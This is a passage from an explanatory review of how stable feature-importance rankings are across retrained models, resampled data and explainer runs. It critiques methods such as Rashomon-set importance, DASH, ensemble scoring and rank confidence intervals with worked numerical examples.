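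An analyst can also miss instability by varying only the random seed, because a ranking that stays the same across seeds may still depend heavily on which rows were in the training data. XGBoost has no randomness left when it uses every row and every feature for each tree, so 50 seeds produced 50 identical models. When the researchers kept the seed fixed and trained on different samples of the rows, 45 pairs were unstable.

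The paper's results for language models are only suggestive, as it acknowledges. After the small model DistilBERT was fine-tuned with five seeds, 14.5% of adjacent word pairs had unstable attention scores, which measure how much emphasis the model's layers put on each word. Adding random noise to the model's weights made 88% unstable. The paper uses the noisy versions to represent the full Rashomon set, but it reports no test that they were as accurate as the original.

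### How large is the imbalance?

Gradient boosting, the method XGBoost uses, builds trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on area, it also captures some of the signal that rooms could have supplied, so later trees gain less from splitting on rooms. Area becomes what the paper calls the first mover. If the first tree had split on rooms instead, rooms would have had the advantage.

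The paper derives a formula for the size of this advantage. It assumes that the first mover captures all the signal it shares with the other feature, which leaves rooms with a fraction 1 − r² of its variance. It also assumes that the number of splits on each feature follows these remaining signals, and that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits. The ratio of the two scores is then

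1 / (1 − r²)

This grows without limit as r approaches 1. The researchers compared it with the split counts of real XGBoost models, trained on artificial data with two groups of five correlated features:

| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
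| Trees of depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the formula predicts a tenfold advantage, but the measured advantage is between 1.3-fold and 2.6-fold. The main reason for the gap is that one split divides the data into only two groups, so it captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing r² with 0.6r² in the formula gives a 2.18-fold advantage for trees with one split, close to the measured 2.16, although the researchers chose 0.6 to fit these data. For trees of depth 10, the advantage is already 2.23-fold at a correlation of 0.3, so most of it must have another cause.

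The paper claims that the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest, so the ratio is infinite at any positive correlation. The flats are a counterexample. If we minimise half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights, with unlimited data, both weights equal 1 − λ/(1 + r) until the penalty is large enough to remove them together. With λ = 0.2 and r = 0.95, each weight is 0.90. The lasso can still drop a correlated feature in a small sample or when the true weights are unequal.

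Random forests should be less lopsided because they train their trees independently. The paper argues that the ratio for equally important features approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, but doesn't test this.

### Does the conditional Shapley value help?

The models for the flats give nearly the same outputs on realistic inputs, and differ mainly on flats with a large area and few rooms, or a small area and many rooms. Marginal Shapley values use these unlikely combinations, while conditional Shapley values avoid them. For a flat with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the model with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 has marginal values of 1.5 and 0.5. At r = 0.95, its conditional values are 1.025 and 0.975.

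The model with the opposite weights has the opposite conditional values, so the order still flips, but the disagreement shrinks from a factor of three to about 5%. *The Attribution Impossibility* is right that conditional values can't give a stable order to features with equal effects, but this instability matters little if the values are nearly equal. The drawback, as before, is that conditional values also give credit to features the model doesn't use.

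The paper's experiments don't settle how well this works in practice. They used the "interventional" mode of a standard SHAP package, which by the paper's own account is not an exact version of conditional SHAP. The results for unequal effects are also inconsistent. At a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate for effects that differ by 0.2 is 48% in one table and 0% in a finer series of tests.

### When only one model is in use

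A feature ranking can be correct for a deployed model even if equally accurate models rank the features differently. Suppose an estate agency uses the model with weights of 1.5 for area and 0.5 for rooms. Area has three times the weight of rooms in the agency's quotes. An analyst who averaged this model with the one that swaps the two weights would report that the features are equally important, which is wrong for the model the agency uses.

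*The Attribution Impossibility* accepts that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking, and that the conflict arises only when people retrain, compare or audit models. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection depended on which model the researchers used. That is a serious problem for a lender that retrains every month and wants consistent explanations. But if a single model made the decision, the other 24 provide no evidence about why it rejected an applicant.

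Analysts have to look at more than one model before making claims about the world, such as "area matters more than rooms to buyers". A different random seed could have reversed that conclusion without making the model any less accurate.

### Averaging scores or averaging models

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine models, and they estimate different things:

| Approach | What it estimates |
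|---|---|
| Model class reliance | The lowest and highest score among good models |
| Rashomon Importance Distribution | How scores are spread over good models and resampled datasets |
| DASH | The average score over repeated training runs |
| Scoring one ensemble | The score of the best possible predictor |

To compute the Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID), the analyst resamples the dataset many times, finds the full Rashomon set for each resample, and computes the feature's importance in every model in the set. For any value k, RID gives the share of models in which the importance is at most k, averaged over the resamples. The analyst can then read off a mean, an interval or the chance that the importance is close to zero. Models that do well on many resamples count more often, so a fluke in one sample affects RID less than it affects the ends of a range of importance values.

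Turning a range into a distribution, however, requires an assumption about how to weight the models, because the data only determine which models are good enough to be in the set. RID counts all models in a Rashomon set equally. If the class contains many slightly different trees that use area and few that use rooms, area will look more important. For continuous classes, the analyst has to choose how to measure the volume of the set.

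Donnelly and colleagues connect RID to the process that produced the data by assuming that models with nearly the same losses as the true process also have nearly the same feature importances. They argue that this is realistic for linear models, among others. Collinearity makes it less realistic. For the flats at r = 0.95, a model within 2.5% of the lowest error can have a permutation importance for area of 4.4 instead of 2. At r = 0.99, a model within 0.5% of the lowest error can be just as far off.

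RID also requires the analyst to list or sample the good models, which is feasible only for simple classes such as small decision trees. Donnelly and colleagues used RID to search for genes that predict HIV levels in patients, and it picked out one, LINC00486, that nobody had studied in connection with HIV. The gene's true importance is unknown, so this result is a lead to test in the laboratory.

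DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) is a simpler method in which the analyst trains many models independently and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion to the impossibility paper, reports that using independent models largely removes the first-mover effect in linear data with strong correlations. In an artificial test with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%.

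Averaging over seeds removes only the randomness of training. A linear regression has no such randomness, so 25 runs on the same 1,000 flats would give identical weights and rankings. At r = 0.95, a new sample of flats could still reverse the ranking. DASH can therefore produce a stable ranking on one dataset that doesn't hold on the next. The analyst can reduce this problem by training each model on a different resample.

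Averaging also doesn't produce ties by itself. The paper proves that equally important features get equal averages if each has been the first mover equally often, but in a real set of models the averages will differ slightly, so the analyst needs a test to decide when to report a tie. The breast cancer results also look better than they are. The flip rate for perimeter and area was 30% with averages of 25 models and zero with averages of 50. Only 50 models existed, so every average of 50 presumably used the same ones, and the flip rate had to be zero. The paper's formula implies a flip rate of about 14%.

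Paillard and colleagues propose averaging the models' predictions and then scoring the combined model. For the flats, averaging the models with weights (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) gives a model with weights (1, 1), which is the best predictor. Its permutation importance is 2 for each feature. Averaging the two models' separate scores also gives a tie, but at about 2.5, because each model's score includes the effect of its own errors.

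The difference can be more serious for LOCO, which retrains the model without the feature. The best full model has an error of 1 and the best model without area has an error of 1.0975, so the true LOCO importance of area is 0.0975. Each lopsided model has an error of 1.025, so even if we compare it with the best model without area, its score is only 0.0725. Averaging a thousand such scores doesn't change the result, but averaging the two models before computing the score reduces the full model's error to 1 and gives the correct score.

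Paillard and colleagues prove that the error of complex models is usually the main source of error in LOCO and in SAGE, a Shapley-based score of how much each feature improves predictions. In theory, for LOCO with squared error, combining B models multiplies this error by c + (1 − c)/B, where c is the correlation between the models' outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 55% of its original size. More diverse models would reduce it further.

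They tested this on three artificial problems with 20 features each, where they could estimate the true importances from very large samples. Scoring the ensemble separated relevant from irrelevant features better than averaging the individual models' scores. It also gave more accurate LOCO values overall, although averaging sometimes had lower variance. Stability is therefore a poor goal by itself, since a method can return the same wrong answer every time.

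They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people. An ensemble of ten models explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. Scoring the ensemble identified two insulin-related proteins, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, as important, though their scores were hard to distinguish from zero when averaged across the individual models. Both proteins have known links to body fat, so the result is plausible, but nobody knows the correct ranking for these data.

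For permutation importance, Paillard and colleagues expect little difference between the two approaches, because the model's error should cancel when the same model predicts both the original and the shuffled data. Their formal result assumes limits on how strongly features can depend on one another, and strong correlation can prevent this cancellation. When we shuffle area, the two lopsided models have errors of 5.45 and 1.55, which average 3.5, while the best model's error is 3. Their average error exceeds the best model's by 0.5 on the shuffled data but by only 0.025 on the original data. This difference of 0.475 is the amount by which the averaged permutation score exceeds 2.

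The conflict with DASH arises only because DASH takes absolute values before averaging. Marginal SHAP values are linear in the model, so averaging them over models that share a reference distribution gives exactly the values of the averaged model. If some models give area a positive weight and others a negative one, the effects cancel in the ensemble but not in DASH. The disagreement is much larger for LOCO and SAGE, because they measure prediction error.

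### Training a model for identifiable attributions

These approaches all work with the models that ordinary training produces. *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues, 2025) changes the training instead. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to related observations, such as neighbouring moments in a recording, and different ones to unrelated observations. The paper's method, xCEBRA, adds regularisation (an extra penalty during training) and a new way of computing attributions from the trained network's gradients.

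A penalty alone would not be enough, since an L2 penalty can give a reproducible but wrong split, as it did for the judge's length and formatting. Schneider and colleagues also give theoretical grounds for expecting their attributions to recover the Jacobian of the process that generated the data. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each output of that process changes with each input.

The tests check which entries of this table are zero. That is the weakest kind of knowledge about importance, and it would not settle the question about the flats, because area and rooms both affect the price. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the data and applies only to models trained in this way, so an analyst can't use it to interpret an ordinary model that somebody else has trained.

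## How much evidence does it take to trust an importance ranking?

Importance scores change when an analyst retrains the model, draws new data or reruns the importance method. We can trust the order of two features only if the gap between their scores is large compared with how much that gap varies.

### The gap and its variation

Suppose feature A scores 0.02 higher than feature B on average over all the models that a training procedure could produce, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across those models. If the difference is normally distributed, B scores higher than A in a single model when the difference falls more than 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 standard deviations below its average, which happens 34% of the time. Two independently trained models give different orders 45% of the time.

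Averaging the scores of n independently trained models divides the standard deviation by √n. The chance that the average has the wrong order is then

Φ(−√n × gap / standard deviation)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

| Models averaged | Standard deviation of the average gap | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.022 | 19% |
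| 17 | 0.012 | 5% |
| 34 | 0.009 | 1% |

To reduce the chance to 5%, the analyst needs (1.645 × standard deviation / gap)² models, which is 17 here. If the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the analyst would need 68. The analyst would need about 120 for perimeter and area in the breast cancer data of *The Attribution Impossibility*, where the standard deviation is about 6.7 times the gap.

These calculations treat the average gap as known, but the analyst has to estimate it from the same models. With 17 models, the average puts the features in the right order 95% of the time, but a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the gap only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the analyst needs about 39 models.

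The required number of models also depends on the assumption of normal variation. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) proves a bound that doesn't need this assumption. If two scores are independent and their variances add up to at most ε times the squared gap, their order is right with probability at least 1 − ε. In our example, we would need 125 models for this bound to guarantee the right order with 95% probability.

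Assuming that the weights are independent is risky when features are collinear. In the example of the flats, one weight rose by as much as the other fell. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, their difference then has a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 0.14 if they were independent. The analyst can avoid the assumption by computing the difference within each model and measuring how much it varies across models.

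### When the gap is zero

If the average gap in importance between features A and B is zero, A ranks first half the time, whether the ranking comes from one model or an average of 17 or 17,000. Averaging makes the measured gap smaller but leaves its sign random. The features are tied, so a ranking that puts either one first is wrong, however many models are averaged.

An analyst who keeps training models and tests for a difference in importance after each one will eventually find a "significant" gap even if there is no real difference, because every test is another chance of a false alarm. It is better to set the number of models in advance or use a test that allows for repeated checks.

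Data can show that a gap is small, but not that it is exactly zero. With 100 models, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.01 on either side of the estimated gap. If the estimate is close to zero, the analyst can report that the features are tied to within about 0.01. With only five models, the interval extends at least 0.04 on either side, so the same estimate would leave the order unresolved. This is a weaker finding than a tie because one feature might still be clearly more important.

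### What an interval covers

An analyst can repeat four sources of variation:

| Source of variation | How to repeat it |
|---|---|
| The method's own sampling | Rerun SHAP or LIME on the same model and inputs |
| Evaluation data | Compute the scores on a new sample of inputs |
| Training data | Retrain on new or resampled data |
| Random seed | Retrain on the same data with another seed |

A confidence interval accounts only for the sources of variation that the analyst sampled repeatedly. Suppose one of the models in our example happens to score B above A by 0.01. If the analyst scores this model on 100,000 inputs, the interval for the gap could be narrow enough to exclude zero. The analyst could correctly conclude that this model relies more on B, but not that the training procedure usually produces models that do.

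Repeatedly sampling one source of randomness doesn't average out the others. Suppose the analyst scores all 17 models on the same small evaluation sample, and the choice of sample shifts every model's gap by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The chance of ranking the two features in the wrong order is then 27% instead of 5%, and adding more models can't bring it below 25%. To reduce it further, the analyst needs more evaluation data.

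Rerunning the method is the easiest of these checks, and any claimed change in scores should at least exceed the difference between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how SHAP and LIME scores change when numerical features are grouped into bins. With five or more bins, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between two runs on the same input. A user who compared one run before grouping with one run after couldn't have distinguished the effect from noise.

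Changes in the data over time are harder to account for, because past retraining may not resemble future retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* simulated 50 rounds of retraining on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, adding 5% noise each time. The rank correlation fell from 1 to 0.18 by round 31, then rose to 0.42 by round 50. Averaging over seeds in the first round would not have revealed this drift.

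### Confidence intervals for ranks

A ranking of 20 features involves 190 pairwise comparisons, so some are likely to be wrong even if each one is reliable. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2024) therefore gives each feature an interval of possible ranks. At the 90% level, there is at least a 90% chance that all the intervals contain the true ranks. The true ranks are those that the same model and importance method would give with unlimited repetitions of whichever step the analyst repeated.

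The method starts with a table of independent repetitions, such as the absolute SHAP values of every feature for each of 50 inputs. A paired t-test then compares the average scores of each pair of features, using the difference between their scores on each input to allow for correlation.

The analyst then adjusts the p-values for the number of tests. Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below an earlier one. An alternative, Min-P, uses resampling to estimate how the tests depend on one another. A feature's best possible rank is one more than the number of features that significantly outscore it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number it significantly outscores.

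Neuhof and Benjamini applied this to a model of bike rentals with seven features, using 50 inputs and Holm's procedure at the 90% level. Here rank 1 is the most important:

| Feature | Average absolute SHAP value | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3 to 4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 3 to 5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 4 to 5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 |
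| Day | 5.7 | 7 |

Hour and year score significantly higher than working day, while weather and day score significantly lower. The differences from temperature and month are not significant, so working day could rank third, fourth or fifth. When the researchers drew 1,000 samples of 50 inputs each, the order varied, with working day just ahead of month in 69.4% of samples and just behind it in 29.1%.

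We can also use the intervals to find candidates for the top K features. For K = 3, we keep every feature whose interval reaches the top three, which gives hour, year, temperature and working day. There is at least a 90% chance that these four include the true top three. Choosing the features after seeing the intervals doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the guarantee covers all the intervals together.

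Features that are truly tied get overlapping rank intervals. In a model with 118 features that checks whether two records describe the same place, 31 features had an importance of zero, and each got an interval covering the 31 lowest ranks. An ordinary bar chart would have put them in an arbitrary order.

In simulations with normally distributed scores, the intervals covered all the true ranks almost 100% of the time. The target was only 90%, so the intervals were wider than necessary. A simpler method that resamples the data and records the range of each feature's rank fell below 90% coverage in some conditions.

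The guarantee can fail badly when a few inputs have extremely large scores. In one example with 30 features, the intervals based on Holm's procedure covered all the true ranks in only 8% of samples of 100 inputs and 1% of samples of 3,000. Min-P did better, but its coverage also fell, from 63% to 14%. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend replacing the t-test with a robust test in such cases. But a robust test may address a different question, since one based on medians, for example, doesn't compare the averages that define the scores.

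One study examined variation in training by treating each model's permutation scores as one repetition. It trained random forests on samples of 3,000 records from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and compared intervals from 10 models with intervals from 40. With 10 models, much of the ranking remained uncertain. The intervals don't cover variation in the evaluation data, because all the models used the same 600 evaluation records. The training samples must have overlapped too, since the full dataset has only 6,172 records. A new dataset could therefore change the ranking more than these intervals suggest.

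### Testing only the top features

Many users care only about the first few features in a ranking. With 20 features, Neuhof and Benjamini's method adjusts for 380 one-sided tests, most of which don't involve those few. Goldwasser and Hooker get more from the same data by focusing on the top of the ranking.

Goldwasser and Hooker first test whether the feature with the highest observed score also has the highest true score. Because the highest observed score is likely to be partly luck, they calculate a p-value for the feature against each other feature, conditional on its having ranked first. They verify its rank only if the largest of these p-values is at most α, the error rate the user accepts. When the comparison with the runner-up gives the largest p-value, this becomes an ordinary test of the difference between the top two scores. With α = 0.05, that difference has to exceed 1.96 times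 its standard error.

If the first rank passes, the procedure tests the second feature against all those below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails. The chance that any verified rank is wrong is at most α. In another version, the user chooses K in advance and tests only whether the K top-ranked features are the true top K, in any order.

These guarantees hold if the estimated scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. That is a good approximation when Shapley values are estimated by drawing separate random samples for each feature, but less so when collinear features are compared across retrained models. KernelSHAP, a faster estimator, uses the same samples for all features, but the procedures still kept the error rate below α in the experiments.

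Goldwasser and Hooker trained neural networks on five datasets, chose 30 inputs from each and estimated the Shapley values 50 times per input. They took the most common ranking as the correct one. For α = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the highest error rates for any input were 4%, 8% and 12%. Runs that verified nothing counted as free of errors, so these figures don't show how often the tests were useful. For more than a quarter of the inputs from a German credit dataset, the tests couldn't verify even the top feature at α = 0.05. The median number of verified ranks was one at that level and two at α = 0.2. These failures came from SHAP's sampling alone, since the model and the inputs stayed the same.

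More computation can fix this if the true scores differ. The number of samples needed for each of two features is roughly

(z / gap)² × (variance of A's samples + variance of B's samples)

where z is 1.96 for α = 0.05. If the scores are 0.30 and 0.25, and individual samples have a standard deviation of 0.5, this gives about 770 samples per feature. A gap half as large would need four times as many.

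Goldwasser and Hooker built two algorithms that keep sampling until they verify the top K. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test that remains valid however often it checks the results. StableSHAP uses the formula above to decide how many samples to draw. When it can't tell which of two features ranks higher, it discards their samples and draws new ones, so it draws most of its samples for features near the top that are close in importance. For one input from a census dataset, it needed only the initial 100 samples for marital status, which was far ahead of the other features.

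SPRT-SHAP is more conservative. It made few errors, but at α = 0.1 there was no dataset on which it verified the order of the top five features for every input, although it could verify the top five as a set. StableSHAP's highest error rates were exactly 10% at α = 0.1 and 20% at α = 0.2. Its tests are independent because each uses fresh samples, but every new attempt is another chance for error. If two features are exactly tied and α is 0.1, each attempt has a 10% chance of ranking one above the other. Limiting the number of samples reduces this risk and is a good idea for users who suspect a tie.

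### How much do separate runs overlap?

The methods so far measure the uncertainty of an average, but someone who runs an explainer only once needs to know how reliable a single run is. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure this in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* by running an explainer many times on one prediction and estimating the distribution of each feature's scores.

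For any two features, they draw both distributions on the same axis and calculate

1 − (area under the lower curve / area under the higher curve)

where the lower and higher curves are taken at each point. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair has a separation of at least some threshold, which they set at 0.9.

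If the scores are normal with the same standard deviation σ, the separation is (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = gap/(2σ). A separation of 0.9 requires a gap of at least 2.7σ. If the two scores are also independent, a single run reverses the order about 3% of the time at that gap. In our example with a gap of 0.02, the same assumptions give a separation of only 0.36. Running the explainer more times gives a better estimate of the separation but doesn't increase it, because the overlap between single runs stays the same.

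Conti and colleagues prove that the separation approaches 1 if the explainer's scores converge to the true importances and these all differ, but they don't bound the chance of a wrong ranking. Scores that converge to the wrong values also get a separation of 1. Two features with equal average scores can look well separated if their scores have different spreads. For normal distributions, a spread 12 times as large is enough to pass the 0.9 threshold, although each feature scores higher half the time.

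The experiments compared SHAP, LIME, DiCE (which looks for small changes that alter a prediction) and random scores on four tabular datasets, running each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs. For a random forest trained on heart disease data, SHAP's k matched or exceeded LIME's for 74% of inputs, and LIME's matched or exceeded SHAP's for 36%, with ties counting for both. On two other datasets, SHAP gave practically the same scores every time. On data about mobile phones, DiCE did little better than random scores, which matched or exceeded its k for 82% of inputs.

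SHAP's advantage depends on the sampling budget, since enough samples would make its scores almost identical from run to run. The advantage also covers only the explainer's randomness, so a SHAP ranking with perfect k-stability could still change completely when someone retrains the model.

A group of features can be more stable than the order within it. In data on customers leaving a company, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest for about 60% of inputs, but its top four were clearly separated for only about 30%. A user of those explanations would do better to list six features without ranking them than to list only the top four.

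### How stable are rankings on real datasets?

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) compared feature rankings from models trained on different random splits of the same dataset. They used 13 classification and 13 regression datasets, including data on spam, house prices, gene activity and bike rentals. They split each dataset 100 times and used 70% of the observations for training each time. They trained linear models, decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and neural networks. Their importance scores included coefficients, split gain, permutation importance, Shapley values and several gradient methods.

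Their main measure, average overlap, calculates the share of features that two rankings have in common in the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten, then averages those ten shares. Identical rankings score 1. Swapping only the first and second features lowers the score to 0.90, while swapping only the ninth and tenth lowers it to 0.99.

Stability was generally low and depended heavily on the dataset. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty scored 0.806 on a dataset of tumour genes but 0.224 on DNase sequencing data. On the DNase data, permutation importance for a random forest scored above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. Random forests gave the most stable rankings on average, with either split gain or permutation importance. Shapley values and the neural network methods were the least stable.

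Any two of the training sets shared about 70% of their observations, so rankings from entirely separate data would probably have been even less stable. Comparisons between datasets are less reliable, because average overlap depends on the number of features. Two random rankings of 13 features score 0.42 on average, while two random rankings of 13,000 features score almost zero. The wine data, with 13 features, would therefore score much higher than the tumour data even if all the rankings were random. This may also partly explain why rankings were more stable in regression than in classification.

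Gan and colleagues also found that accurate models did not necessarily have stable rankings. On the tumour data and four other classification datasets, the methods had similar accuracy but very different stability. On the wine data, accuracy was only about 0.5 on the study's scale, but stability was around 0.9 for most methods. Across methods within each dataset, accuracy and stability were significantly related in only two cases, and in one of these the neural networks did very badly on both.

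This is good evidence that analysts can't use accuracy as a substitute for testing stability. It doesn't prove that accuracy and stability are unrelated, because many of the models had nearly the same accuracy, which makes any relationship hard to detect, and the comparisons across datasets had only 13 points for each method.

The way a study measures stability can change which model looks best. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings over 190 pairs of seeds. Across all 47 features, a linear model had the most stable ranking, with a mean rank correlation of 0.917, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. Many features had scores near zero in the tree ensembles, so the order of those features was mostly noise.

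The tree ensembles had the most stable top five features. The study measured the overlap between two top fives by dividing the number of features they shared by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for the tree ensembles but only 0.38 for a neural network, slightly below the 0.43 that two top fives with three features in common would score. For someone who reads only the top of the list, this measure is more relevant than the correlation over all 47 features.

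### Disagreement between methods

More repetitions can't make two methods agree if they define importance differently. Gan and colleagues found little agreement between methods on the same data, except among tree-based methods, among linear models, and between permutation importance and the model it was applied to. The methods they compared often differed in both the model and the importance score, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the disagreement.

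*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit model with 17 features. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but two random top tens would share about six on average. For the eight shared features, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.43, with a p-value of 0.18. The correlation excludes the most serious disagreement, which is that LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked only eleventh under SHAP.

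Sarpong and Commey propose checking for simple explanations before concluding that two methods disagree. The analyst first makes sure that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their reference distributions and their rules for absent features. The analyst then reruns each method with a larger sampling budget to measure its error. Sarpong and Commey call a disagreement substantive only if it remains when all of these match.

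*The Attribution Impossibility* compared several importance methods on 50 breast cancer models and found that pairs of features whose order was unstable under one method tended to be unstable under another, with a correlation of 0.47. The paper concludes that collinearity causes the instability, not the method. The correlation does suggest a common cause, but it accounts for only about 22% of the variation, so the choice of method probably matters too.

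## What should a report say when only relative importance is known?

Many importance charts show each feature's score as a percentage of the total, so they leave out the absolute size of the effects even if the analyst has measured it.

### What normalising removes

Suppose shuffling two features raises Model A's loss by 0.42 and 0.18, and Model B's by 0.014 and 0.006. The totals are 0.60 and 0.02, but the features' relative importances are 70% and 30% in both models. If each model has a loss of 0.50 before shuffling, shuffling the top feature raises the loss by 84% for Model A and by 3% for Model B. Readers who see only the 70% and 30% shares can't tell that Model B hardly uses either feature.

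Normalising also hides noise. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.005, the 70% share has a standard error of less than 1 percentage point for Model A and about 19 points for Model B. Shares can also fall outside the range 0–100%, because shuffling a useless feature can lower the loss slightly by chance and give that feature a negative score. For example, scores of 0.014 and −0.004 would give shares of 140% and −40%.

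Permutation importances don't generally add up to the model's improvement in accuracy, so a share of their total is not a share of that improvement. In the example of the flats, if area and rooms are uncorrelated, shuffling either one raises the squared error by 2, for a total of 4. But a model that always predicts the average price has an error only 2 higher than the best model's. Shapley-based scores such as SAGE do add up to the improvement in accuracy, so their shares have a clearer meaning.

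### Splitting a feature

Suppose a loan model's report gives credit history 40% of the total importance, income 35% and length of employment 25%. If the analyst splits credit history into two equally important parts, late payments and existing debts, each part gets 20% and income moves to the top. The model hasn't changed, so whether income is "the most important feature" depends on how the analyst groups the features.

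When a feature is split into two parts, their shares don't always add up to the original share. Suppose a well-fitted model gives both parts of credit history the same weight, and we measure importance by how much the squared error rises when a feature is shuffled. If the parts vary independently and by the same amount, each gets half the original score. If they always move together, shuffling one part changes the prediction by half as much as shuffling the original feature, so the squared error rises by only a quarter as much. Scores of 40 for credit history, 35 for income and 25 for a third feature then become 10, 10, 35 and 25. Credit history's combined share falls from 40% to 25%, and income's rises from 35% to 44%.

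Shuffling the two parts together restores the score of 40, so an analyst should decide which features belong together before looking at the results, and score each group as a unit. This matters for lists like the 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile*, which include several near-synonyms for depth. The ratio of income to employment stays at 35:25 throughout, so a ratio between two named features is safer to report than a feature's share of the list's total.

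### When importance is one minus a p-value

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained a generalised additive model (GAM) to predict an answer's overall rating from the scores of ten language-model judges. Each judge rated answers on one quality, such as truthfulness, harmlessness or clarity, and the GAM adds up one smooth curve per judge. The overall ratings came from a language model playing 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a CEO.

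The GAM explained 57.5% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 49.8% for a simple average of the ten judges. The researchers defined each judge's importance as 1 minus the p-value of its curve. Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked highest by this measure, and honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth ranked lowest.

A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if a judge had no effect. It depends on the size of the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so an importance score of one minus the p-value combines the size of a judge's effect with the precision of the estimate. Suppose one extra point from judge A raises the predicted rating by 0.5, with a standard error of 0.25, and one from judge B raises it by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.01. Judge A's importance is 0.954 and judge B's is above 0.999999, although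 A's effect is ten times as large.

The score also rises with the amount of data. Here are two judges with fixed effects, if the estimates are exactly right and the standard error is 0.1 with 100 answers:

| Number of answers | Importance for an effect of 0.1 | Importance for an effect of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| 1,600 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |

With unlimited data, every judge with any effect gets an importance of 1, so the score can't rank them. A judge with no effect has a p-value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its importance averages 0.5 across new datasets and exceeds 0.95 in one dataset out of 20. At best, the score helps determine whether an effect is zero, which is the weakest kind of claim about importance.

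Harmlessness could get a low score in the study by Sprejer and colleagues even if the personas strongly disliked harmful answers. If nearly all the answers were harmless, the harmlessness scores would hardly vary, and the standard error would be large. For example, if harmlessness scores varied an eighth as much as truthfulness scores and each point had the same effect on the rating, the estimated effect of truthfulness might be 8 standard errors from zero and that of harmlessness only 1, giving importances of 1.00 and 0.68. This matters because Sprejer and colleagues call the low score for harmlessness concerning for safety-critical uses and suggest that the results could help identify redundant judges to remove.

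Overlap between judges has a similar effect. If two judges' scores correlate at 0.9, each standard error is about 2.3 times as large as it would be without the overlap. Honesty may have ranked low partly because the truthfulness judge measured something similar.

The researchers repeated the analysis in 20 training runs, found that the importances varied little, and concluded that the GAM had captured consistent patterns rather than noise. However, they describe varying only the regularisation (by up to 20%) and the number of pieces in each curve (by up to two) between runs, not the answers or ratings. Similar fits to the same data should give similar p-values. The runs show that the ranking doesn't depend much on these settings, but they can't be used to separate the size of an effect from the precision of its estimate.

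Averaging over 20 new datasets of the same size would not fix this, because the result would still depend on the sample size and the noise in the ratings. In another test, the researchers replaced the rating from one random persona with the average of all 14, and the variance explained rose to 69.5%. Less noisy ratings usually give smaller standard errors, so a judge's importance could rise even if its effect on the rating stayed the same.

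With a GAM, the analyst can easily report each judge's effect directly, as the change in the predicted rating between a low and a high score from that judge, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, with a confidence interval. This separates the size of the effect from the precision of the estimate. The effects would still describe simulated ratings, which Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge they did not check against human ratings.

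### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rules that implement it, Regulation B. It isn't enough to cite internal standards or a failed credit score, as the trade group America's Credit Unions notes in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

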